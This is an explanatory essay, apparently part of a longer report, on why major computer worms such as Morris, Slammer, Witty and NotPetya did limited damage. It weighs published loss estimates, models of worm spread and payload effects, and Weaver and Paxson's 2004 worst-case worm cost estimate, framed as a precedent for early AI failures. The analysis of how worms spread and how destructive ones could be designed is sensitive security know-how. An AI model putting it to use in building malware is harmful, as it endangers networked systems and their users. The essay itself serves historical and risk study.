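# Why the most damaging computer worms stayed below catastrophic scale

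## What worms have cost and what would count as catastrophic

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network without attaching itself to another program. The best known include ILOVEYOU (2000), Slammer (2003), Conficker (2008), and WannaCry and NotPetya (both 2017). Together they infected millions of machines, stopped work in companies, hospitals and ports, and cost their victims billions of dollars. None caused mass deaths or a loss that a large economy could not absorb.

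Some people expect the early failures of AI systems to stay limited, and this record looks like a precedent because worms repeatedly escaped their authors' control and did limited harm. Whether the precedent applies to AI depends on why worms didn't do more damage. Answering that requires a reasonably firm estimate of the damage they did, and the published figures are much less reliable than their constant repetition suggests.

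### How a worm does its damage

In the strict sense, a virus inserts itself into another program or document and travels with it, while a worm is a self-contained program. Some worms still need human help to spread. SoBig, MyDoom and ILOVEYOU arrived as email attachments and did nothing until the recipient opened them. Slammer and WannaCry spread without human help by contacting machines over the network and using a flaw in each machine's software to start running there.

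A worm like Slammer can infect only its vulnerable population, which is all reachable machines that have the flaw it uses. A patch is a software update that removes the flaw, so every machine that receives it leaves that population. Nicolas Papernot, a computer engineer at the University of Toronto, says in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that worms have historically used a fixed set of flaws, so fixing those flaws kept the worm off every updated machine.

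A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch exists. In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, issued an emergency update for two flaws. The flaws let an attacker seize full control of a server, according to Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026). They were zero-days for at least four days, because the update came out on 21 October and Amazon had recorded attempts to use them on 17 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). Patching surged for two days after the release, then fell sharply. Nearly a week after the release, 32.5 million PHP services still showed a vulnerable version number, though that count probably includes some repaired machines, because Linux distributions often fix PHP without changing its version number. Defenders nevertheless largely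 averted the expected wave of mass website hacks, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026).

A worm's damage depends on how many machines it reaches, what it does to each one, and how long repair takes. The effect on each machine matters as much as the number reached. The payload is the part of a worm that does something other than spread, such as erasing or stealing data, and some worms have none. A worm on a million machines that technicians can clean in an hour each may cost less than one that leaves a few large companies without working computers for weeks. In *The Economic Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, a report for the US Congress, Cashell, Jackson and colleagues (2004) expected any attack that was limited in scope and short-lived to have small effects on the wider economy. They also thought that a firm's ability to restore its operations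 might matter almost as much as its ability to keep attackers out.

### Two meanings of catastrophe

Insurers use the word "catastrophe" for fairly ordinary events. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, points out in *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?* (2026) that about 70 events a year count as property catastrophes in the United States alone, and that most are small. Johansmeyer, who has compiled the main public list of losses from large computer incidents, adapts the insurers' usage. He defines a cyber catastrophe as an event with a significant number of victims and losses of at least $800 million in 2025 dollars. He chose that figure only because a threshold of $1 billion would have removed two events from an already short list.

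Testing the claim that worms have stayed below catastrophic scale requires a much higher threshold. A worm would be catastrophic if it caused mass deaths, or losses of about 1% of world output. That is roughly $1 trillion, more than a thousand times Johansmeyer's threshold. "Damage ceiling" here means only that no worm has reached this threshold, not that none could.

Some hypothetical scenarios do reach catastrophic scale. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, commissioned one in 2023 in which an attack on the global financial system costs $3.5 trillion over five years. In an earlier scenario, from 2015, a cyber attack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) gives such figures little credence because their makers had almost no data on historical losses to extrapolate from, and he tries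 to supply some.

### Twenty-four events since 1998

Johansmeyer searched public sources for large incidents and found 24 between 1998 and 2024, with 93 loss estimates from 20 sources. If an event had only one estimate, he used it. If it had several that were close together, he used a figure near their average or the one from the most credible source. When estimates diverged, he used his own judgement, as he acknowledges. The table shows his results and the range of estimates he found for seven of the best-known worms. Converting to 2025 dollars roughly doubles the figures from 2003.

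| Worm | Year | Chosen estimate, dollars of the time | In 2025 dollars | Range of estimates found, dollars of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig | 2003 | $37bn | $73bn | $30bn–$37.1bn |
| MyDoom | 2004 | $38bn | $72.8bn | $4bn–$38.5bn |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | $15bn | $32.3bn | $7.7bn–$15bn |
| Conficker | 2008 | $9.1bn | $15.9bn | $9bn–$9.1bn |
| NotPetya | 2017 | $10bn | $13bn | $3bn–$57bn |
| WannaCry | 2017 | $4bn | $5.2bn | $4bn |
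| Slammer | 2003 | $1bn | $2bn | $0.75bn–$1.2bn |

The 24 events cost about $356 billion in total, an average of $14.8 billion each. Six of them were neither worms nor viruses. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 began with a faulty software update. Change Healthcare and CDK were attacks on single suppliers whose customers shared the losses, MOVEit was a mass theft of data through a file-transfer program, and Zeus and CryptoLocker were criminal tools that did not spread by themselves. Removing these six lowers the total by less than $12 billion, so the full sum is still a fair guide to what worms and viruses have cost.

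The list also leaves out large losses to a single victim, such as those from the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax. State attackers account for a modest share of the losses it includes. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts that share at $40 billion, which matches the combined losses from NotPetya, WannaCry and Yaha, a worm that came out of the India-Pakistan conflict of 2002 and 2003.

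Natural disasters cost the world about $320 billion in 2024, close to the total for all 24 computer events over 27 years. The worst year on the computer list, 2003, reached a little over $130 billion. Johansmeyer's slides of January 2026 put the 2024 cost of natural disasters at $635.8 billion, but the lower figure is enough for this comparison.

Losses also fell steeply after 2007. Fourteen of the 24 events, with 82% of the losses, date from 1998 to 2004, and two more came in 2007. The eight events since then total about $40 billion over 17 years, and only Conficker exceeded the list's average loss. Johansmeyer suggests in the article that the field's growing maturity has become a protection, but in his slides he lists the cause of the fall, and whether it can last, among the questions that still need rigorous research.

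### How far the numbers can be trusted

Many of Johansmeyer's sources are popular "ten worst viruses" articles that copy figures from one another, so five matching estimates may all come from the same source. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, he had a single source, which gave a range from $250 million to "several billion". He settled on $1 billion and called the result "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". His article also contains small inconsistencies. For example, its summary by category adds up to about $378 billion, while its event-by-event list totals $356 billion.

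The largest figures have some of the weakest support because they rest on damage estimates from the early 2000s by mi2g, a British security consultancy that did not publish its method. Johansmeyer used mi2g's figure, or the one closest to it, for SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen, which together make up 57% of his total. He also says mi2g was the only source for eight of his findings, but does not list them. Mimail and Yaha, two 2003 worms for which he found only one estimate each, appear to be among the eight, and including them brings the share to about 68%.

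Other security specialists distrusted the firm. Forno (2004), in *mi2g*, called it a "FUD Factory" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). *Security Through Soundbyte* focused on mi2g in attacking firms that marketed their statistics as "intelligence". Hochmuth (2004), in *Mi2g responds to criticism over its security study*, reported on a dispute over mi2g's finding that 65% of nearly 240,000 hacked computers ran Linux. Forno was reacting to a news alert about corporate hate sites, and Hochmuth's story concerned operating systems, so neither is direct evidence against the SoBig figure, but they do give reason to doubt a firm that asked readers to take its numbers on trust.

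Johansmeyer defends mi2g despite knowing of the criticism. He thinks the context of its estimates suggests that some method lay behind them, which is possible. He also writes that other experts' attacks are perhaps the best sign of the firm's credibility. That argument fails, since a firm can draw criticism simply by being wrong.

An independent estimate from the period suggests lower losses than Johansmeyer's. Cashell and colleagues collected the consultancies' totals for 2003, which ranged from $13 billion for worms and viruses only to $226 billion for all overt attacks. They described the method behind such totals as "basically anecdotal". The $13 billion figure covers every worm and virus of the year, yet it is about a third of what Johansmeyer assigns to SoBig alone, so the two figures cannot both be right.

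Part of the fall in losses after 2007 could also reflect a change in who was making the estimates, because mi2g's estimates cluster in the years when losses were highest. Dropping all six of these events is a strict test, and it leaves about $50 billion for 1998 to 2004, or some $7 billion a year, compared with an average of under $2.5 billion a year since 2007. But ILOVEYOU accounts for $32 billion of that $50 billion, and without it the two periods have similar annual averages. A real decline is still plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

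NotPetya, a recent and much-studied case, has the same problem. The usual figure of $10 billion came from the White House. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, estimated a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, which Johansmeyer sets aside as an extreme outlier from a fluid method. He says the remaining estimates fall in a tight range of $8 billion to $10 billion, but the lower figure comes from an off-the-cuff remark he made at an insurance workshop. The agreement among the remaining estimates is therefore weak evidence that they are accurate.

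### Which worm was the worst, and why the ceiling holds anyway

NotPetya comes tenth on Johansmeyer's list, though people often call it the costliest cyber attack in history. It would come thirteenth at the bottom of the RAND range and first, by a narrow margin, at the top, which is about $74 billion in 2025 dollars.

SoBig and MyDoom are just as hard to rank. An earlier version of Johansmeyer's list, with 21 events in 2023 dollars, put MyDoom ahead, at $66.6 billion to $65.2 billion, but the 2026 version reverses the order. The figures attributed to mi2g also differ between sources. Johansmeyer cites the firm for $38.5 billion on MyDoom, while Donelan's *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, quotes it at $22.6 billion, far behind SoBig. The message also passes on a 2004 estimate of $52 billion to $103 billion for a worst-case worm, and it credits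 mi2g with multi-billion-dollar figures for Bugbear and Dumaru, neither of which is among Johansmeyer's 24 events. Any claim about "the most damaging worm" therefore depends on one source's estimate and should name that source.

These choices affect the ceiling much less. SoBig, the most expensive entry, would have had to cost almost 14 times as much to reach $1 trillion. All 24 events together cost about a third of that. Measuring losses as a share of world output narrows the gap somewhat, because the economy was smaller in 2003, but every event would still fall well short even if its losses were three or four times the estimate.

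It is also unclear whether the estimates are too low. Companies have strong incentives to conceal attacks, as Cashell and colleagues note, which lowers estimates, but security vendors and publishers gain from alarming figures, which raises them. If mi2g's critics were right, the true losses in the worst years were further below the line than the table suggests.

A better reason for confidence than adding up estimates is that a loss of 1% of world output would be hard to miss in economic statistics. Cashell and colleagues, writing in April 2004, just after the two costliest worms on the list, judged that no reported attack had yet been large enough to have significant macroeconomic consequences. Their judgement covers only the years up to 2004. In *What happened in Black October?*, Wilson (2026) surveyed a run of serious attacks in October and November 2026, including the theft of $6.3 billion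 from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. He found no radical shift so far in the scale of damage that hackers can inflict, but he did find that unskilled attackers could now do serious harm.

These figures don't include deaths, which are the other half of the definition. No worm is known to have killed people in large numbers. That is weaker evidence than a death count would be, although mass deaths would be even harder to overlook than a recession.

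Several explanations have been offered for why worms stayed below catastrophic scale, and more than one may be true. Most worms may have done limited damage because they carried no destructive payload. The people who wrote them may have wanted money, intelligence or attention, and may have chosen not to do harm they could have done. Each worm may have had too few vulnerable machines to infect. Redundancy may have limited the losses by letting work move to other machines, routes or suppliers. Patches may have removed targets before or during an outbreak. Defenders may have learned enough from each worm to reduce the damage from the next. Repair may also have been fast, because restored software works as well as the original, while a wrecked power station has to be rebuilt. Several of these limits were present in most outbreaks, so the informative cases are those where at least one was missing.

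## Morris and Slammer, which spread fast and destroyed nothing

The Morris worm of 1988 and Slammer in 2003 spread before anyone could organise a defence, and neither had a payload. They disrupted universities, banks and a nuclear plant but erased no data, and most victims were working again within days. This suggests that fast defence was not the main reason worms did limited harm.

### How a student's worm overloaded its hosts

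On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It could infect Digital VAX and Sun Microsystems Sun-3 computers running versions of the Unix operating system from the University of California, Berkeley. Some copies got in through flaws in two standard programs, one for email and one for looking up users. Others guessed passwords or used settings that let machines accept logins from each other without a password.

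Morris wanted only to prove that a worm could spread across the Internet, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001), which drew on court documents and interviews. Morris declined to comment for the article. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, infers from the worm's design that Morris wanted it to run everywhere unnoticed, but treats its true purpose as unknown. Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, thought an accidental release unlikely, because the code included measures to avoid capture and no mechanism to stop the spread. He also allowed that Morris might have meant to clog the Internet.

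To go unnoticed, the worm had to avoid piling up on any one machine. Each new copy therefore checked for an existing one, and if two were running, one would eventually quit. Morris worried that administrators would exploit this check by programming their machines to report a copy that wasn't there. According to the court documents, he therefore had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported an existing copy. Spafford found a slightly different rule in the code, under which one copy in seven never looked for others and never quit.

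The rule might have done little harm if the worm had reached each machine only once or twice. But infected machines kept attacking their neighbours, including those that already had the worm, so permanent copies accumulated. Copies that were due to quit made this worse by doing much of their password guessing first. Copies also sometimes failed to detect each other on a heavily loaded machine, so the limit on copies weakened as a machine filled up.

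*A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) records what this did to the main computer in the University of Utah's computer science department. The worm arrived at 8:49 p.m. Pacific time, when the machine normally had at most two jobs waiting to run. By 10:01 it had 16, and at 10:06 it reached its limit of 100 active processes and became unusable. An administrator killed all the copies at 10:20, but by 10:41 new infections had pushed the queue to 27, and he shut the machine down.

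Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. The usual figure of about 6,000 is a rough estimate. Seeley, writing three months after the outbreak, said only "hundreds or thousands". Orman says the worm infected at least one in 20 Internet computers, while eWeek says one in ten. A better figure is unlikely because, as Orman explains, administrators repaired their own sites and nobody mapped the worm's progress.

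### Repair by mailing list and telephone

Berkeley staff had worked out two of the worm's methods by 8:40 p.m. Pacific time, less than three hours after its first known trace, and started switching off the services it used. Keith Bostic, a programmer there, sent out a fix for the email flaw just before 3 a.m. and one for the other program the following evening. Teams at Berkeley and MIT shared their work, and by midday on 4 November they had disassembled the whole worm.

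Spafford reports that a workshop held soon afterwards by the National Computer Security Center attributed the Morris worm's quick defeat almost entirely to an informal "old-boy" network of Unix specialists. By luck, about 40 important administrators and programmers were in Berkeley that morning for an annual meeting. Many other administrators learned of the problem from newspapers or television.

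Some defensive measures also slowed the repair. Many sites disconnected themselves from the Internet, which kept the fixes from reaching them. Andy Sudduth, a friend of Morris at Harvard, posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm, but it arrived almost two days late because an administrator trying to contain the outbreak had shut down a gateway on its route.

The first fix for the Morris worm took about nine hours, and by then the worm had spread across the United States. The fix probably came too late for most victims, though this is hard to confirm without a count of them, and disconnecting may have spared some sites. Cleanup cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to the court documents. Restarting a machine didn't help while its neighbours were still infected, because the worm returned within minutes. Once administrators had closed the flaws, they had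 little else to repair. Most systems were back within days, although some sites had not reconnected after three weeks.

Files survived the Morris worm because it deleted only those it had created, though Spafford thought Morris could easily have added destructive commands. Bostic later asked eWeek's readers to imagine a version written to delete all the data on its hosts. That may not have been possible on some machines, since Seeley notes that the worm couldn't count on having the privileges needed to alter other programs. A copy with an ordinary user's rights might have erased that user's files but not the whole disk. Even so, some losses would have been permanent, since the MIT machine with the earliest known trace of the worm had no tape backups.

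### Ten minutes in January 2003

After the Morris worm, the US Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, or CERT, to coordinate responses to such outbreaks. CERT issued an advisory about Slammer on the day it appeared, but by then the worm had run out of new machines to infect.

Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but automatic patching was not yet common, so administrators had to learn of the patch and install it themselves. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first 30 minutes. The paper treats this as a lower bound because mistakes in the worm's random number generator kept many copies from ever contacting the monitored addresses.

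*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), the same researchers' first report, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (plus or minus one second) during the first minute. Code Red, a worm that infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, had taken about 37 minutes to double. Code Red had to wait for a reply from each address it tried. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed.

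*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) describes the spread of worms that pick addresses at random. If *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, *a* grows at the rate *K* × *a* × (1 − *a*), where *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine can infect per hour at the start. At first almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected, so growth is exponential. Later, growth slows because more and more attempts reach machines that are already infected. Unless someone removes machines from the vulnerable population in time, the worm eventually infects nearly all of them, and *K* determines only how long that takes.

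Administrators had some time to act against Code Red. Staniford and his co-authors inferred that slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems had been fixed in the 11 days between its first two outbreaks. Slammer reached more than 90% of its vulnerable population in ten minutes.

Slammer's growth followed the expected curve closely until its own traffic slowed it. After about three minutes, infected machines were trying more than 55 million addresses per second. Many networks had no capacity left, and some shut down under the load. New copies had to share connections with older ones, so each added less to the spread. Even so, few of the worm's targets escaped infection.

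Slammer sent nearly all its traffic to addresses it couldn't infect, so congestion wouldn't necessarily slow a worm that chose its targets better. *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (Staniford, Moore and colleagues, 2004) simulated a worm that started with a list of vulnerable machines. The worm reached 95% of a million machines in about half a second and used roughly 10 gigabits per second, compared with Slammer's peak of 165 gigabits per second.

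Within an hour, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. They could do so with little disruption because its packets were easy to recognise and used a port, or numbered channel, that carried little else of importance. If the worm had used the port for web pages, Moore and colleagues argue, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm. The filters relieved the congestion, but operators applied them long after Slammer had infected almost every machine it could. The researchers also point out that a worm that stopped transmitting after ten minutes might have gone unidentified for hours or days, leaving its author with 75,000 machines to misuse later.

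Slammer was easy to remove because it existed only in a server's memory and wrote nothing to disk, so restarting the server erased it. But an unpatched server could be infected again. IT World Canada reported that the remedy was to restart the server and then patch it or close the port the worm used.

### Bank machines, emergency calls and a nuclear plant

Slammer's traffic alone did considerable harm. Part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did the data-entry terminals used by emergency call staff in Bellevue, Washington. Airlines cancelled flights. In most cases, infected machines had flooded their own organisation's network, either filling its Internet connection or crashing the equipment that directed traffic.

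Slammer also entered the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the owner's firewall would have stopped the worm, but it came in through a consultant's data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall, then spread to the plant's network. The plant's computer engineers hadn't heard of the patch. Operators lost a display of the plant's main safety readings for 4 hours 50 minutes and the computer that monitored plant processes for 6 hours 9 minutes.

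Neither loss affected the systems that controlled and protected the reactor. The commission explained in *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003) that US rules required safety-related systems to be isolated from other networks or able only to send data to them. This is a strict form of segmentation, which means dividing a network so that an infected part cannot reach the rest. An analogue backup for the safety display also kept working, according to a news report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News.

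The plant was also lucky that its reactor held no fuel when Slammer arrived. It had been out of service since early 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor's lid. Edward Markey, a member of Congress, wrote to the commission to ask what would have happened in a running plant, and whether staff could have safely shut down the infected server there (Markey, 2003). His questions were fair, because operators use both of the lost systems to follow pressure and temperature during accidents, as CBS News reported. The isolated protection systems would presumably have worked in a running reactor too, but operators would have had less information during an accident.

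### What redundancy protected

The Internet's redundancy may also have limited the damage. Data can usually take several routes between two points, so the loss of some routes need not stop traffic on the rest. The evidence from Slammer partly supports this explanation. Most backbone providers, the companies that run the main long-distance links, seem to have remained stable, but there were some reports of disruption among them, and Internet routing records show a substantial disturbance.

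Most of Slammer's failures happened at the edges of the Internet, where a single infected server could fill a site's whole connection and cut off every other computer there, infected or not. Spare routes between distant cities couldn't help an office whose own connection was full. During the Morris worm in 1988, large parts of the Internet also lost email, and the operators of Milnet, the US military's network, disconnected it from the rest. The parts that stayed connected carried the fixes, and Spafford concluded that the Internet's openness had helped defeat the worm as well as spread it.

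Redundancy can therefore explain why traffic kept moving between most places, but not why the victims still had their data, because extra routes can't restore an erased disk. A spare server also helps little if it has the same flaw as the first, since the worm can infect both. The backup display at Davis-Besse was analogue, so it kept working when the plant's network failed.

### Harm to machines and harm to systems

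The lack of a destructive payload better explains the low damage. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers who studied Slammer, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. Defenders would not have had time to prevent it. Owners who restarted their servers would then have found empty disks and needed backups to recover. Witty, a worm released the following year, carried a destructive payload.

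Even if defenders could not have limited the losses, a destructive Slammer would probably have stayed below catastrophic scale because so few machines were vulnerable to it. Johansmeyer's estimate of $1 billion for the actual outbreak is about $13,000 per infected machine the researchers recorded. To reach $1 trillion, the average loss would have had to be about $13 million. Some database servers hold records worth that much to their owners, but an average that high is hard to believe, even if the true number of infections was twice as large.

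This calculation multiplies the harm to one machine by the number of machines to get the total harm. In *The Morris Worm*, Christopher Kelty of the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that computer security researchers understood worms this way. He points out that in catastrophe insurance, a collection of policies can carry a risk that nobody could predict by adding up the risks of each one. He sees a closer parallel in research on infrastructure, where the danger comes from connections between systems, such as a power grid that depends on networked computers. In his view, security researchers paid little attention to such connections and concentrated on fixing flaws in individual machines.

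Slammer's side effects support his concern. The emergency call staff in Bellevue lost their terminals because of network traffic, and many uninfected computers lost their connections. A count of infected machines doesn't include these losses. An estimate of total cost should in principle include them, but it can't show how they would have grown if the outage had lasted for weeks or coincided with another emergency.

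Kelty's description doesn't fit every researcher. Before Slammer appeared, Staniford and colleagues had warned that control of a million machines could do enough damage to matter in a war between nations, partly because the Internet had become critical infrastructure. But they were thinking of deliberate attacks, and Kelty also says that the field was preoccupied with malicious intent and had almost no concept of a "normal accident", a breakdown that arises from a system's ordinary design and use. Slammer's author and motive remain unknown, but the worm picked its addresses at random, so nobody had aimed it at an emergency call centre.

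## Witty and the 2004 estimate of a worst-case worm

Witty, which appeared in March 2004, spread quickly, much as Slammer had, but it also corrupted the disks of the machines it infected. Most earlier worms had lacked a destructive payload. Witty did little damage overall because few machines were vulnerable to it, and it infected only about 12,000. Two months later, two of the researchers who had studied Slammer estimated the cost of a destructive worm that reached 50 million machines.

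### Twelve thousand firewalls

Witty attacked firewalls sold by Internet Security Systems (ISS), an American company, through a flaw in the component that inspected messages from a chat program. Another security company, eEye, found the flaw on 8 March. According to Weaver and Ellis's *Analyzing the Attacker* (2004), ISS released repaired versions the next day, but the release notes for one product didn't mention a security fix, so customers had little reason to update quickly. The two companies announced the flaw on 18 March, and Witty began to spread on the evening of the 19th, Pacific time.

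In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) tracked the outbreak by monitoring a large block of unused Internet addresses, which received about one in every 256 copies that the worm sent to random addresses. The number of active hosts levelled off after 45 minutes, and they inferred that Witty had by then infected almost every vulnerable machine. They put the total at no more than 12,000.

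More precisely, Witty reached about nine-tenths of the vulnerable machines that were running that Friday evening. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, counted 12,451 infected addresses in the first 75 minutes, some of which probably belonged to the same machine. They also found that a mistake in the worm kept it from ever trying about 10% of all addresses, so it missed roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines. (Weaver had written a year earlier that Witty contained no significant bugs.) Other vulnerable machines were switched off that evening. Hundreds more became infected on Saturday morning as their owners turned them on, and smaller numbers followed on Sunday and Monday.

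Shannon and Moore call Witty the first widespread Internet worm with a destructive payload. That is true of worms that spread without human help, but ILOVEYOU had already overwritten certain types of files on the computers of people who opened it. Unlike the victims of earlier worms, Witty's victims had all taken the trouble to install a firewall. Shannon and Moore concluded that defenders could not rely on users to install patches in time.

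Witty is not among Johansmeyer's 24 events. To reach his threshold, it would have had to cost about $35,000 per infected machine in 2004 dollars. To reach roughly $440 billion, or 1% of that year's world output, it would have had to cost more than $36 million per machine. No plausible payload does that much damage to an ordinary firewall or office computer, so the small number of vulnerable machines is enough to explain why Witty stayed far below catastrophic scale.

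Witty's author may have chosen that small population on purpose. Schneier points out in *The Witty Worm* that someone who wanted the widest spread could have waited for a flaw in more common software. He thought Witty would have been the most damaging worm yet if it had used common Windows flaws. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds, far too many for a single copy to have found by chance. Kumar and colleagues traced the early infections largely to one US military site, where 110 of the 135 infected machines appeared within those ten seconds. They concluded that the attacker had started with a list of targets, and speculated that he was an ISS insider who knew where the company's products were used.

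Weaver and Ellis had earlier favoured a different explanation for the fast start, which was that the attacker already controlled those machines. They considered several motives, including damaging ISS's reputation and attacking one of its customers without concern for anyone else. Nobody has established which is right. In either case, the worm's author wanted to do harm but had a narrow target, so we can learn little from Witty's small total about what a malicious author with a wider target could have done.

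### Whether a worm can destroy its hosts and still spread

Before Witty, many people believed that a successful worm had to leave its hosts working. A column that HITB reposted as *Witty extinction* describes this as a supposed basic tenet of worm writing, since a worm that destroys its hosts also destroys its means of spreading. If the belief were correct, it would limit the damage worms could do, because none could be both very destructive and very widespread.

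The same idea has a long history in biology. A parasite that takes more from its host may reproduce faster, but it may kill the host before spreading to another. Biologists once expected parasites to become milder over time for this reason, but others later challenged that view (Wikipedia, *Optimal virulence*, 2021). Ebert and Bull (2008) call this trade-off the foundation of many models of how virulence evolves, though they discuss several of its shortcomings.

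For a worm, the condition is easy to write down. Let *R* be the number of new machines that one host infects before it stops working, at a time when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. *R* is the rate at which the host infects others multiplied by the time it survives. If *R* is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak grows. In the standard model of epidemics, the share *a* of the population that eventually becomes infected satisfies

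*a* = 1 − e^(−*Ra*)

With an *R* of 2, a worm eventually infects about 80% of vulnerable hosts, and with an *R* of 3, about 94%. Destroying infected hosts therefore protects the rest of the population only if destruction is faster than transmission, or nearly as fast.

Witty was nowhere near meeting this condition. About one Internet address in 360,000 belonged to a vulnerable machine, so a host had to send about 360,000 copies to find a victim. That took around six minutes at 970 copies a second, the average speed Shannon and Moore gave for the peak of the outbreak. After every 20,000 copies, the worm tried to overwrite a 64-kilobyte piece of a disk. It chose among eight possible disks at random, so on a host with only one disk, about seven attempts in eight did nothing. Kumar and colleagues found that 52 of the 100 hosts they examined had only one. Such a host would on average have lost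 about two pieces of its disk by the time it infected another machine. Most such losses would not have stopped the computer at once.

Half of the infected machines were inactive after 12 hours. Shannon and Moore think this was mainly because the payload had crashed them, although filtering and repairs also contributed. At 357 copies a second, the lower average speed they give for the whole outbreak, a host that lasted 12 hours could have infected about 40 others if enough targets had remained. Witty infected nearly all of its targets in 45 minutes, so the crashes came much too late to protect them.

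The biological comparison also fails more generally because a worm's payload is separate from the code that copies it, and the worm's author decides when each runs. A parasite, by contrast, harms its host largely by using the host's resources to reproduce, so more harm and faster reproduction tend to go together. A worm also doesn't evolve during an outbreak, so selection doesn't favour milder copies over harsher ones.

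The trade-off between destroying hosts and spreading can still limit slower worms. If Witty had needed people to open an email attachment, each host might have infected few others before it failed. A host also finds new victims faster when more of the addresses it tries are vulnerable. With as many vulnerable machines as Slammer had, each Witty host would have found its first victim about six times sooner. A worm that attacks common software can therefore destroy its hosts more quickly and still spread.

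### Monoculture and the largest possible outbreak

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), published six months before Witty, the security specialist Daniel Geer and six co-authors, including Schneier, warned about the size of vulnerable populations. They called the dominance of Microsoft Windows a monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that one disease can wipe out. Computers that run the same software share its flaws, so an attack that works on one can spread quickly across networks to the rest. They also argued that Microsoft had tied its products closely together to keep customers from leaving, and that the resulting complexity created more flaws. They wanted governments to encourage a mixture of systems.

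A trade association representing several of Microsoft's competitors published the paper, which gave critics a reason to question its motives, but they also disputed its substance. David Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, argued in *Monocultures Are Hard to Find in Practice* (2003) that computers running the same system can differ in their versions, settings and additional programs, and that an attack may depend on any of these. Witty provides some support for this, because it could infect only machines with one version of the flawed component. Customers with an older version were safe from infection, though Weaver and Ellis thought the worm might have crashed their machines.

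Another criticism is that uniformity helps defenders. An organisation with one system has to learn only one set of safe settings and test each patch once. Fred Schneider and Ken Birman argued in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009) that a monoculture can be a sensible defence if it is combined with automated diversity, which makes each copy of a program internally different. An attack that depends on the exact arrangement of a program's memory may then work on one machine but only crash the program on another.

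Both sides can be right, because a mixture of systems reduces the size of the largest outbreak more than it reduces the number of outbreaks. Suppose 100 million computers are divided equally among four systems. A worm that uses a flaw in one system can reach at most 25 million machines, but someone might now find such a flaw in any of the four. The average loss over many years could therefore stay the same or even rise. But the largest single outbreak matters most for catastrophic scale, and on that point Geer and his co-authors had the better argument.

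Customers of a fairly small company lost their machines to Witty even though the company's software was far from universal. Shannon and Moore took this as evidence that using uncommon software gives little protection. But Witty couldn't infect the rest of the Internet, which ran different software. Software diversity gives less protection against an attacker who has flaws for several systems at once, which is one of the advantages Weaver and Paxson gave their imagined attacker.

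### The cost of 50 million ruined machines

In *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004), Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson tried to estimate how much a country at war with the United States could damage American businesses and government with a worm. They wanted to know how seriously society should take the threat and how much it should spend on defence. In *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*, Bekker (2004) describes their hypothetical attacker as having experienced programmers, months to prepare and large networks for testing the worm. Weaver and Paxson thought a terrorist group could attempt something similar, but with fewer zero-days and much less testing.

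"A Worst-Case Worm" (2004) assumed that the worm used an unknown flaw in a common Windows service and infected 50 million computers. It based that number on Blaster, a Windows worm of August 2003. About eight million infected machines had contacted Microsoft for its removal tool, even though Blaster appeared almost a month after the patch and Microsoft had spent that month urging people to install it. With no patch available, many more machines would have been vulnerable. A sixfold increase is plausible, but the Blaster data are also consistent with a threefold or tenfold increase.

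The model is a simple multiplication:

damage = machines infected × (restoration + downtime + expected data loss + expected hardware loss)

Restoration is the direct cost of getting a machine working again, and downtime is the value of the work its user cannot do in the meantime. The last two terms are averages over all infected machines, because only some would lose valuable data or need new hardware. In the higher case, restoration stays the same and the other three costs double.

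| Cost per machine | Baseline | Higher case |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | $20 | $20 |
| Downtime | $560 | $1,120 |
| Expected data loss | $200 | $400 |
| Expected hardware loss | $260 | $520 |
| Total per machine | $1,040 | $2,060 |
| Total for 50 million machines | $52bn | $103bn |

The paper gives the cost of a machine with damaged hardware as $2,400 in one place and $2,600 in another. The expected loss of $260 matches the second figure if one infected machine in ten suffers such damage. Using $2,400 instead would lower the baseline total to $51 billion, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

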